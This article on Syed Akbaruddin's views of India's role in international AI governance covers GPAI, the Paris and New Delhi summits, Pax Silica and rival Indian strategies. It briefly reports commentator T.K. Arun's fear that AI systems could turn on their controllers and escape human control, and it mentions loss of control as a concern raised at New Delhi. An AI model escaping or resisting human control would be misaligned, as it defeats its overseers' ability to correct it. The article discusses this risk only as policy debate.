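# Syed Akbaruddin on India's role in global AI governance, from GPAI to the 2026 AI Impact Summit

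## Akbaruddin's career and India's three roles in AI diplomacy

Syed Akbaruddin (born 1960) is a retired Indian diplomat who represented India at the United Nations from 2016 to 2020. He now writes on public policy, including what India should seek from international rule-making on artificial intelligence. Governments pursue this rule-making at the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a body of mostly wealthy democracies), the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and, since 2023, a series of international AI summits. Most of what they have agreed is voluntary. India's claim to a leading place rests on having chaired GPAI in 2024, co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025 and hosted the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

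### Akbaruddin's career

Akbaruddin joined the Indian Foreign Service in 1985. He served at India's UN mission in the 1990s, then in Islamabad and Jeddah, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Shri Syed Akbaruddin*, an official biography. From 2006 to 2011 he worked in Vienna for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes. He headed its unit for external relations and policy coordination and later became special assistant to its director-general. He was the foreign ministry's spokesman from 2012 to 2015, and he retired in April 2020 at the end of his term as permanent representative to the UN in New York. Few Indian diplomats have also worked as international civil servants. The AI forums described below have neither the inspectors nor the binding agreements that the agency has.

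He became dean of the Kautilya School of Public Policy on 1 June 2021, according to New Lines Institute's *Syed Akbaruddin*, and still held the post in August 2026, according to the Reserve Bank's biography of him. That month he also began a four-year term as a part-time director on the bank's board. The University of Hyderabad announced that a cabinet committee had approved the appointment. All three of India's AI roles came after he left the foreign service, so he writes about them as a commentator, though one with a government appointment.

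### Chairing the Global Partnership on AI

Governments launched GPAI in 2020 to bring states and experts together on the responsible use of AI. It had 29 members in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023). GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) gave members no legally binding rights or obligations. The group was to run applied projects and put existing OECD principles into practice rather than develop high-level norms or policy. This matters for India's claim because India later chaired a group that had left norm-writing to others.

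The chair's powers were modest too, since a lead chair could steer the agenda but not make decisions alone. Three members led GPAI's council in staggered one-year terms, each serving as incoming support chair, then lead chair, then outgoing support chair. The incoming chair proposed the themes for the following year. The lead chair ran the council's meetings, could call extra ones, normally hosted the annual summit and spoke publicly for the members under the guidance of the Executive Council, where every member had a seat. A proposal generally needed a two-thirds majority if any member objected to it.

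Accounts differ on when India held the chair because the terms were staggered. In November 2022, Singal (2022) reported in *India to assume the Chair of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* that India would take over from France, but the same article listed Japan as lead chair and India as incoming chair. Ministers confirmed the latter arrangement in the Tokyo declaration of GPAI (2022), which welcomed India's election as "Incoming Chair for 2023" and named Japan as lead chair for that year. India was incoming support chair in 2023 and lead chair in 2024. The December 2023 summit added to the confusion because India hosted it in New Delhi while Japan was still lead chair.

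Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened that summit with a call for a global framework on the ethical use of AI. He also suggested a software watermark for AI-generated material and an audit that would sort AI tools into red, yellow and green by capability, according to PM India's *In India, we are witnessing an AI innovation spirit*. Neither proposal appears in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which ministers approved on 13 December. (It is also called the New Delhi Declaration, a name it shares with later texts of 2024 and 2026.) But the ministers did back India's plan to promote "equitable access to critical resources" for AI research, including computing power, datasets, software and testbeds. They made sustainable agriculture a new priority, probably at India's suggestion, since proposing themes was the incoming chair's job. They also promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent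 and unique identity".

That independence was already at risk, because the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum with Canada and France that expired the same month, and the members had failed to agree on a new one. They extended the old one by six months. A working group, initially of 18 members, then presented two options, a secretariat outside the OECD or a joint body with it. The Executive Council chose the joint body in March 2024, according to the concept note from GPAI (2024). Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi in July, in a declaration from GPAI (2024). The new partnership kept the GPAI name. It began with 44 countries, according to an Indian government report that GPAI published.

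India is not an OECD member, so the terms of the merger mattered more to it than to most other members. All members take part on an "equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD. Consensus replaced the two-thirds vote, so India, like any other member, can block a new member or a work programme. But the partnership works under the OECD's rules of procedure, and countries that want to join must commit to the values in the OECD's recommendation on AI. That is a drawback for a government that wants more developing countries to take part, because newcomers have to accept a text that the OECD wrote.

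In the report on the July meeting, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the merger as proof of India's leadership. India did preside over the agreement, and the guarantee of equal treatment is valuable. It is harder to credit India with the choice, because the expiring memorandum had forced it on all the members. India's turn ended that year. Serbia and the Slovak Republic co-chaired the next summit, in Belgrade on 3–4 December 2024. In the summit's declaration, ministers thanked India as "2024 GPAI Lead Chair" (GPAI, 2024).

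### Co-chairing the Paris summit

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved to Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Unlike GPAI, it has no charter or fixed membership. The host government chooses the theme, sends the invitations and leads the work on a closing text. The summit names reflect this freedom, with Britain holding an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

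In his Paris address of 11 February 2025, published by PM India, Modi thanked President Emmanuel Macron for inviting him to co-chair. India had done more substantial work earlier, when Abhishek Singh of the Indian IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry led a working group on AI governance. The group, which surveyed possible rules but did not negotiate them, met for seven months with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, it aimed to find points of consensus and map the field, from technical standards to safety frameworks.

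In the address, Modi called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards". He defined governance broadly, to include managing risk, promoting innovation and ensuring access, especially in the Global South, the developing and emerging countries for which India often claims to speak. He argued that computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest in those countries. He offered to share India's experience with digital public infrastructure, the shared digital systems on which public and private services run. Near the end, he spent two sentences on the worry that machines might surpass human intelligence, answering that humans alone hold the key to their future.

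The summit's closing statement was similar. Its first priority is accessibility, to reduce digital divides (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. A group of founding members launched a platform to support AI in the public interest. The statement contains no legal obligations, deadlines or penalties.

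That version lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Press counts are higher, such as the 64 in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Late additions probably explain the difference, since Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the French presidency had said more countries might sign.

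China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government cited the "national interest", according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, and the US government gave no immediate reason. The refusals showed the limits of India's position. Modi could call for common standards as co-chair, but the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, would not sign even a voluntary text.

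### Hosting the New Delhi summit

India had more freedom as host than in its other two roles. Its officials built the summit around three "sutras", or guiding principles, called People, Planet and Progress. Roughly, these mean that AI should widen people's skills and opportunities, use energy and natural resources sparingly, and spread economic and scientific gains beyond a few countries. The Embassy of India, Kathmandu (2025) described a widening divide, with AI resources held by "select nations and corporations". It promised that the summit, the first global AI summit in the Global South, would move from high-level political statements to tangible progress.

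Seven "chakras", or pillars, turned the principles into topics. Each has its own section in the 2026 New Delhi Declaration and at least one voluntary initiative. The declaration's full text is in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

| Pillar | Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to the basic resources for AI; support for local innovation |
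| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Copying and scaling up successful uses across regions |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Shared tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research capacity |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchange | Sharing practices that can work at scale |
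| Human capital | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook | Preparing workers and officials for AI |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Energy-efficient systems and resilient infrastructure |

"Diffusion" here means the spread of AI into everyday use across government, industry and public services. The declaration uses weak verbs: for most of the initiatives, governments only "take note", which in UN drafting signals neither approval nor disapproval. Endorsing the declaration did not commit a state to sharing computing power or paying for any of the platforms.

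Companies separately made two promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are also voluntary. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that they agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings. These promises are more specific than anything in the governments' text, and the second also meets a practical need in a country with as many languages as India.

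On 21 February 2026, Vaishnaw said the declaration had 88 endorsers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). They were 86 countries and two international organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to an IT ministry announcement reported in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Belgrade embassy's copy lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it evidently dates from between the two counts.

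The United States and the United Kingdom were among the 91 endorsers, alongside China and Russia, which was a clear diplomatic gain for India compared with the Paris summit. Support from the Global South was less impressive. Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union Commission had all signed in Paris but did not endorse this time.

The summits' subject had changed. Bletchley Park was mainly about the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The Paris signatories still praised the Bletchley and Seoul meetings for their work on safety, but their only mention of risks concerned information integrity. The words "risk", "safety" and "governance" do not occur in the 2026 New Delhi Declaration. Its passage on secure and trusted AI favours "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute,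 a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", yet none of it reached the official outcome.

India was only partly responsible for the shift from governance towards commerce, which some policymakers at the New Delhi summit traced to Paris. A few thought the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. But access to computing and data, India's theme since the 2023 GPAI declaration, had moved from one paragraph of that ministerial text to the centre of a global summit by 2026. This is probably the best evidence that the three roles gave India some influence over what governments discuss.

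India's influence over rules is less evident. In Paris, Modi called for shared governance and standards, but the declaration his own government brought to adoption a year later contains no such call. The omission may well have made American support easier to win. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech and urged other countries to build on American technology.

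## What Akbaruddin says India should aim for

Akbaruddin has written little on AI. The known record consists of a question he asked at the United Nations in 2017, an article in The Hindu in July 2025, a column for the broadcaster NDTV in December 2025 and an essay in the magazine India's World in February 2026. The NDTV column is the most reliable guide to his views because it is complete and was published under his name.

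Economic Times' *UN reforms inadequate for challenges world faces* quoted Akbaruddin asking in 2017 whether the planned UN reforms would make the organisation "fit for purpose", given rapid advances in AI, synthetic biology, geo-engineering, directed energy systems (such as laser weapons) and additive manufacturing (3D printing). He was India's ambassador at the time, so he was probably stating his government's position as much as his own. The remark contains no proposal for AI.

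### The AI stack

Akbaruddin's February 2026 essay is very probably *Writing Global Rules for the Age of AI*, in the magazine India's World, although the free online version has no byline. The magazine's editor, Happymon Jacob, wrote in *From the Editor* that Akbaruddin "warns that power ultimately belongs to those who write the rules", which fits the title. In the same issue, Nitin Pai's *India's Paths To AI Power Will Be Many, Not One* credits Akbaruddin with the point that AI has set off a global scramble to establish rules. Some doubt remains because the issue has another essay on global governance, by Santosh Pai.

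The essay opens by calling AI "a power story". AI raises productivity, speeds up military development and widens the gap between states that can innovate and deploy at scale and states that cannot. It is also something a country goes on depending on after the first purchase, because it rests on a "stack" of other things:

- **Inputs**, at the bottom, are critical minerals, chipmaking, GPUs (the processors that train and run most AI models), data centres and electricity.
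- **Capabilities**, in the middle, are talent, training, data and capital.
- **Diffusion**, at the top, is the use of AI throughout the economy and the state. The essay puts rules and standards in this layer too, as they shape AI's spread around the world.

Dependence is easiest to see in AI's physical inputs. A country that cannot make advanced chips has to keep buying them, because demand grows with use and newer models tend to need newer hardware. The supplier can refuse to sell, delay delivery or attach conditions, and a replacement may take years to develop. In his NDTV column, Akbaruddin gives the example of the Netherlands, which controls specialised chipmaking machines that are extremely hard to replace. Minerals can create the same dependence. In October 2025 he wrote another NDTV column on China's export controls, and NDTV's list of his columns summarises its lesson as "diversification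 is destiny". Most countries can generate their own electricity if they can pay for the plants, but a country that rents computing power from abroad depends on the foreign provider and on the laws of the provider's home state.

In the middle layer, India and foreign companies can depend on each other. Akbaruddin points out that India has nearly 20% of the world's chip design engineers, and that many international companies have skilled work done there in their own offices, called "global capability centres". The foreign companies generally own the designs, but they cannot easily leave because, as he puts it, nobody can move thousands of engineers and years of know-how overnight. Foreign capital gives India less protection, since investors can usually withdraw money faster than companies can move a workforce.

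At the top, users become dependent through habit and cost. Once a tax office or a bank has built its services on one company's model, switching means rewriting software, retraining staff and retesting everything. The provider can raise its price or withdraw the model. Standards have a similar effect on whole countries. If buyers abroad accept only products that have passed a certain test, exporters must pass it, whether or not their government had a say in its design.

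### From dependence to the power of rules

Jacob presented the whole issue of the magazine as a choice for India between remaining a rule-taker, which adopts rules written by others, and becoming a "rule-shaper", which influences what they say. In his summary, Akbaruddin's contribution is the claim about power and rule-writing. Combined with the essay's opening, it gives roughly this argument:

1. AI adds to national power.
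2. A state can use AI at scale only if it has access to every layer of the stack.
3. Whoever controls a layer can set terms for those who need it.
4. Rules and standards belong to the top layer and determine how AI spreads.
5. So whoever writes the rules has power over everyone who uses AI.

The conclusion follows only if rules can constrain the states and firms that own the chips and models. If those owners can ignore a rule and still withhold their products, they keep the power. The United States showed how difficult it is to constrain them when it declined to sign even a voluntary text in Paris.

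Akbaruddin does not defend this premise in the essay's opening, and his NDTV column, *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub*, suggests the opposite. He writes there that "the countries that control the hard inputs will shape the rules for everyone else", and compares them to a small group with the keys to a warehouse, whose entry rules bind everyone else who needs the goods. If so, writing rules is more a result of power than a source of it, and India could chair many meetings without becoming a rule-shaper.

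A state that owns little itself can sometimes bind the owners if they want to sell to its people. The European Union's AI Act does this by applying to foreign companies that put their systems on the EU market. India, with its huge population, might attempt something similar. Akbaruddin thinks market size gives little leverage, writing that "markets get courted, but capability nodes get seats". (A capability node is a country that others rely on for some skill or product.) The European example suggests that he is too pessimistic about rules for the use of AI inside a country's own borders. His view is more convincing for supplies, because a large market does not guarantee chips in a crisis, when sellers may have more buyers than they can serve and governments may tell them whom to serve first.

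### Capability before membership

The column responded to Pax Silica, an initiative the United States announced in December 2025 to secure trusted access across the AI stack, from minerals and chips to logistics. Its eight initial partners were Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Akbaruddin argued that each had a chokepoint to offer, meaning a stage of production with so few suppliers that they can hold up everyone else. Australia has minerals, for example, and the Emirates have money and energy for data centres.

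India was not among them. Some Indians took this as a snub and others said it did not matter. Akbaruddin disagreed with both and thought the real issue was whether India was gaining capability fast enough for others to treat it as "a partner rather than a customer". *Pax Silica Minus India* (2025), by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, found no cause for alarm yet but pointed readers to his column for a different view.

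Akbaruddin worried about countries outside supply-chain coalitions. He acknowledged that these coalitions can help their members coordinate standards and withstand shocks. But members also protect each other first in a crisis, and they write rules that others have to follow without having shaped them. Countries outside could face delays, extra paperwork, higher costs and uncertainty "at the worst possible time".

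"Capability is the priority," Akbaruddin wrote, and membership "is the consequence, not the prize." He did not recommend that India ask to join at once. He named two areas where India could make the fastest gains over the next two to three years.

The first was the processing and recycling of critical minerals. The government had already approved an incentive scheme of ₹1,500 crore (15 billion rupees, or about $170 million) and issued guidelines for it in October 2025. Akbaruddin expected this work to quickly protect India from bottlenecks and make it useful to countries that want to rely less on a single supplier. India seems more likely to gain protection than leverage over other countries. A scheme of this size may support useful plants at home, but other countries would depend on India only if it supplied a large share of the minerals they need.

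The second was chip packaging, which means mounting finished chips in protective cases and connecting them so that they work in a device. Specialist firms package and test chips for designers, an industry known as OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). India had approved ten semiconductor projects across six states, and a cluster of packaging firms was forming at Sanand in Gujarat. Akbaruddin chose packaging because it does not require India to leapfrog the most advanced chip factories, a goal he considered unrealistic. He called packaging and testing "key chokepoints in modern hardware", though that is truer of the advanced kinds than of ordinary assembly, which several Asian countries already do on a large scale. India would have to master the advanced kinds to become hard to replace.

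In diplomacy, he wanted India to approach Pax Silica as a contributor, not as a latecomer seeking exceptions. He cited the Minerals Security Partnership, another supply-chain group, which formed in June 2022 and which India joined in June 2023. This precedent shows that India can join such a group late. It is weaker support for his claim that waiting improves the terms, because India can hardly have built much new capacity in a year.

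The same doubt soon arose about Pax Silica itself, whose declaration India signed at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked what had changed in the previous two months. India's output of processed minerals or packaged chips cannot have been the reason. Takshashila had suggested in December that India's absence might be "a temporary bargaining tactic in a larger trade game". That looks like the better explanation, since on 4 February Akbaruddin was already writing about the timing of a trade deal between India and the United States. He could answer that India's design engineers were capability enough. Still, India joined before building most of the new capability, which was not the order he had recommended.

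His advice on capability is still relevant now that India is a member, because a country that contributes little to the group has little to bargain with if the terms change. The line under the headline of his trade-deal column reads, "what proclamations give, proclamations can take away". He was writing about tariffs, but a seat in a group that the United States set up could also be taken away.

### What he said about GPAI, Paris and New Delhi

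Akbaruddin has no known writing on India's year as chair of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), so his view of what India gained there, or should have aimed for, is unknown. He does not mention the chairmanship in the Pax Silica column, and none of the eleven columns NDTV lists under his name between June 2025 and March 2026 is about it. The claims of Indian leadership in GPAI come from the government.

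Akbaruddin wrote about the Paris and New Delhi summits in *India can reframe the Artificial Intelligence debate*, which The Hindu published on 21 July 2025. Three Indian companies that coach candidates for the civil service examinations have summarised the article. Their summaries agree on what its main proposals are, but they are in the companies' own words.

Vajiram & Ravi's *India Can Reframe the Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2025) reports Akbaruddin's view that the Paris summit was supposed to unite the world on AI governance but ended in discord over its final text. He saw an opening for India to act as a bridge between blocs, since it has credibility with several of them. None of the three summaries includes any view on what India gained from co-chairing the summit. His argument would be more convincing if it addressed that role, since India was already co-chair when the split occurred.

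Akbaruddin wanted India to draw together existing frameworks and take the lead in sharing AI capacity with most of the world's population, rather than try to build a global AI authority overnight. He based India's credentials partly on Aadhaar, its digital identity system, and the Unified Payments Interface, which handles instant payments between bank accounts. He thought both showed that technology can serve everyone, not only the privileged. He also thought India's preparations gave it an advantage, because in June 2025 the IT ministry had invited students, researchers, startups and civil society groups to suggest ideas for the summit through MyGov, a government website.

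#### Pledges with a public scoreboard

Each delegation would make one clear, measurable pledge for the year after the summit, and a public scoreboard would show who had kept theirs. A pledge might be to cut the energy use of data centres or to offer AI-based education in rural areas. SuperKalam's *India can reframe the Artificial Intelligence debate* adds the example of cloud access for rural schools.

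This would have avoided the problem in Paris, because a government that rejects a common text can still write its own pledge. However, governments can choose easy targets, and a scoreboard puts pressure only on those that mind looking bad. Someone would also have to check the figures they report, but the summaries contain no information about who would do so.

#### A fund and a language competition

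Akbaruddin wanted fuller representation for the Global South, which he thought the first summit had largely left out of its leaders' discussions. He also proposed an "AI for Billions Fund", financed by development banks and Gulf investors, to pay for cloud credits, fellowships and datasets in local languages. In a separate competition, developers would build models for 50 "low-resource" languages, which have too little digital text for AI systems to learn them well.

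These would affect dependence in different ways. Cloud credits are vouchers for time on somebody else's computers. They make access cheaper but leave the owner in control, and when they run out, a school or startup that has built its work on one provider may find it costly to leave. Datasets and trained people have more lasting value because the receiving country can use them with any provider. The stack argument therefore implies that the fund should favour data and fellowships, although a researcher with no computing power may reasonably want credits first.

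#### A common safety check

Akbaruddin proposed a Global AI Safety Collaborative. Experts had called for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, since the Bletchley Park summit. Many countries had set up AI safety institutes, but he saw no shared global checklist. The collaborative would standardise red-team scripts, incident records and safety benchmarks for the most capable models. It would also offer open evaluation tools, which Vision IAS's *India can reframe the Artificial Intelligence debate* (2025) describes as covering bias and robustness.

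This proposal is the most likely of the five to give India influence over rules. Governments without a safety institute could use the tools directly, and a test that many of them use can become a standard without a treaty. To help write such a test, India would need expert staff and, for the most capable models, access that only the developers can grant, but it would not need to own advanced chips. The Trusted AI Commons in the 2026 New Delhi Declaration, with its shared tools and benchmarks, resembles part of the idea.

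#### A code of conduct for frontier AI

Akbaruddin saw the United States as afraid of overregulation, Europe as committed to strict law and China as in favour of state control. He thought most other countries wanted something in between, and that India could offer it in a code of conduct for frontier AI. The code would build on promises made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Vajiram & Ravi list three requirements:

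- Developers would disclose their computing resources above a certain threshold.
- They would publish the results of red-team tests by outsiders within 90 days.
- There would be a hotline for reporting accidents.

Vajiram & Ravi call this code "voluntary yet enforceable", while the other two summaries call it only voluntary. The phrase could make sense if companies were free to stay out but bound by the code once they joined, as with a contract. That would require a body with the power to punish companies that broke the code, and none of the summaries names one. The stack argument has the same gap. A voluntary code can constrain the owners of frontier models only if they agree to it, and owners with a lot to hide have little reason to do so.

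The summaries give no figure for the computing threshold, and any fixed figure would need regular revision because developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of computing. It is also unclear when the 90 days would begin. If they began at a model's release, the public could use the model for three months before learning what the testers had found.

#### Preventing a split between blocs

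Finally, he proposed that India keep the summit's agenda broad and inclusive, so that AI did not divide into American and Chinese camps. He accepted that New Delhi could only soften the effects of the rivalry, not end it. According to SuperKalam's summary, India is suited to this because of its "non-aligned credibility", meaning its tradition of staying outside the great powers' alliances.

This is hard to reconcile with the column he wrote five months later, in which he expected small groups to write the rules and wanted India to be strong enough to join an American one. A government can try to do both, using a wide forum for shared principles and a narrow one for minerals and chips. But a country mediating between two camps needs both to trust it, and India signed Pax Silica at the summit where it was supposed to bring them together.

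## Other strategies for India and the evidence since the summit

Four other commentators have proposed strategies for India that overlap with Akbaruddin's and in places contradict it. Nitin Pai of the Takshashila Institution wants India to build small groups of countries, one sector at a time. Santosh Pai wants India to offer a middle path in AI governance. T.K. Arun, a former Economic Times editor, thinks India must first build advanced models of its own. Sundeep Waslekar, president of the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, wants India to lead the Global South towards a worldwide agreement to limit computing power.

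Arun and Waslekar signed their articles. The two Pais' essays appeared in the same issue of India's World as Akbaruddin's, and the free online versions have no bylines, but the editor's note makes clear who wrote them. In it, Jacob credits Nitin Pai with the lead essay, which argues for "sectoral plurilateralism" over grand doctrines. This fits the title *India's Paths To AI Power Will Be Many, Not One*. He credits Santosh Pai with a "third path" between trust and development, which matches the "third, or middle, path" recommended in *India's opportunity as a Rule-Shaper on Artificial Intelligence*. Identifying Santosh Pai's essay leaves little reason to doubt that Akbaruddin wrote the one on global rules.

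### Does influence over rules require frontier capability?

In *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?*, Arun (2025) fears that terrorists will use AI to produce anthrax or Ebola, and that AI systems will turn on the people who try to control them. The US government has lifted restrictions on its developers, so China cannot restrain its own without falling behind. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks once they saw that neither could win the nuclear race. Arun wants similar talks on AI, but he expects that the US and China, left to themselves, would begin only after AI had escaped human control. He thinks other countries have to intervene and need capable models of their own to do so. He wants Indian researchers and groups of IT companies to build several, using the cheap shared computing power that the Indian government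 has promised.

A good argument for this is that a country with a frontier model can bargain better. It can offer to limit its model if others limit theirs, and its engineers know from experience which rules are workable.

Akbaruddin also puts capability first, but he means capability in mineral processing and chip packaging. Arun's route would take far more money and hardware. Nachiappan reports in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* that the government had about 38,000 GPUs in February 2026 and planned to add roughly 20,000, but warns that India would still rely on foreign-designed chips and on foreign cloud services, models and capital. In *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, Xavier thinks a competitive Indian language model would require massive investment and calls the country's research budgets "meager".

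Others doubt that a country needs such models to influence AI governance. Sahdev (2025) argued in *India risks becoming an AI rule-taker unless it builds standards fast* that the ability to govern AI now matters more than building the most advanced systems. A columnist in The Goan wrote that countries which deploy AI at scale increasingly shape its governance, but conceded that dependence on foreign computing could leave India's position "rhetorically powerful but structurally constrained". India's history supports both parts of that judgement. Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, when India had no nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers agreed to a partial ban nine years later, on their own terms.

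Waslekar, in *India's AI Gambit*, agrees with Arun that India should stop avoiding the debate about superhuman AI. But he thinks its diplomats can act before its engineers catch up. Writing in mid-2025, he proposed an "AI of Humanity Agreement" with three parts:

- **A cap on computing power** would limit developers to 10²⁸ operations for training a model and 10²¹ for inference, which means running it afterwards. It would last ten years at first, with reviews every five.
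- **A shared laboratory** under international control would work on science, health and climate, on the model of the ITER nuclear fusion project.
- **Three regional centres**, in India, Brazil and South Africa, would train people from across the Global South.

The cap is attractive to India because India is far below it. Waslekar puts it at 100,000 times what Indian language models use, which implies that each of them uses about 10²³ operations. The government has or plans to have 58,000 GPUs. If they all worked on one model without a break, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100 chip, they would need 10²⁸ ÷ (58,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds, or nearly 14 years, to reach the cap. The cap would constrain only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese. Waslekar calls this the reverse of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave five states privileges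 that the rest had to forgo.

For the same reason, the most important companies and governments would gain the least by signing. Waslekar thinks Washington and Beijing may be more receptive than people expect, since neither wants to give up too much control to a few corporations. But in New Delhi the White House rejected centralised oversight, which suggests otherwise. Waslekar also does not say whether the inference limit applies to one answer, one second or a model's lifetime. And as methods improve, developers could build much more dangerous systems under the same training cap well before the ten years were over.

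Akbaruddin's code of conduct also includes a computing threshold, but crossing it would trigger disclosure, whereas Waslekar would forbid crossing his. Akbaruddin's version is easier to accept but would do less to slow AI development.

The events of 2026 only partly support Arun. India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February and became the tenth member of the American-led supply-chain group, according to *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way between the US* (2026), a New York Times report in the Oman Observer. India had no AI companies to match OpenAI or Anthropic, according to the same report, so a country can join such a group without a frontier model. But others had already written the declaration, so India's signature is not evidence that it influenced the terms.

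Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that, in a September speech to the UN General Assembly, Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar defended every country's right to build AI models that suit its own needs. This shows that the government regards model-building as a matter of national autonomy, but not that India can build frontier models or would gain a greater say by doing so. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, came closer to Akbaruddin's point in the same debate when he said that developing countries must be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets".

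Countries without frontier models can therefore join groups and put subjects on the agenda, but they did not bind the companies that own such models in any of these events.

### Do broad forums or small groups now make the rules?

Nitin Pai and four colleagues explained his approach in detail in a policy brief, *India Must Architect Sectoral Plurilateral Blocs to Overcome Geopolitical Coercion* (Sharma, Kadiyala and colleagues, 2026). They recommend forming groups of countries that all worry about economic pressure from the United States and China. Members would cooperate closely in one field without trying to align everything else, and neither great power could join. They propose twelve groups, beginning with space, digital public infrastructure and AI.

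The AI group would consist of India, France, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. France would contribute research and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Emirates would contribute money, Japan would contribute chipmaking, and India would contribute engineers and a large market. Together they would pay for shared computing power and develop open alternatives to American products that are hard to avoid, such as the leading chip-design tools and CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute made a similar case at the time of the New Delhi summit. Punam Singh's *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty* (2026) reported the idea of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which middle powers would pool funds and data.

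Four governments can agree on a shared computing centre much faster than ninety can agree on a declaration, and each has a reason to stay because it needs what the others supply. Pai and his co-authors consider GPAI too broad to protect its members in this way. Small groups could also write rules. The group for digital public infrastructure would set common standards for identity checks, consent and data exchange, and countries that joined later would have to accept the founders' framework. Akbaruddin feared that India would be in the same position if it stayed outside Pax Silica.

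Akbaruddin and Sharma therefore agree about how small groups work but differ over the United States. Akbaruddin wanted India to approach an American-led group as a contributor, while Sharma and colleagues want India to keep working with Washington but have a fallback in case it turns against India. India could in principle do both, but three of the four proposed members might hesitate to fund replacements for American technology, because Japan and the Emirates were among Pax Silica's first partners and India has now joined them.

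India's signing of Pax Silica in February shows that its government finds small groups useful for securing supplies. It is weaker evidence that the government finds them useful for making rules, because Pax Silica deals mainly with access to chips, minerals and other inputs, not with how people should build and use AI.

Santosh Pai's third path needs a much larger audience. He sees "narrow, safety-centric frameworks" at one extreme and state control at the other, and wants India to offer something that combines safety with wide use. Most governments have no frontier companies to regulate and no wish to copy China, so this would give them a position they could support. His proposal is close to Akbaruddin's article in The Hindu, which placed India between the American, European and Chinese approaches. But Akbaruddin's middle way includes specific duties for frontier developers, whereas Santosh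 Pai considers a focus on frontier risks one of the extremes.

Xavier sees no realistic prospect of a global consensus that would produce binding treaties or institutions to regulate AI, and writes that "there are no rooms to join". A contributor to CircleID defends talks among states because they treat governments as formal equals and could still produce binding rules. He argues that forums that include companies tend to give more weight to those with economic power. The same objection applies to small groups, where a country with little to offer may not get in.

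The UN held the first session of a broad forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July, with a second to follow in New York in May 2027, according to ANI's *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's junior foreign minister, said the discussion had to take place at the UN and called the meeting a deciding forum. His attendance shows that India had not given up on universal forums after joining a narrow one. His description was optimistic, since the General Assembly, which created the dialogue, cannot itself impose AI rules on states.

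The following week, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the treaty (Cao and Sun, Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

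India declined to join the Chinese group. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week, suggested security concerns and India's alignments as possible reasons, and warned that India risked isolation. The decision makes it harder for India to claim a middle position, because it has now joined the American group. But it does not prove that India prefers small groups to large ones, since India may simply object to Chinese leadership.

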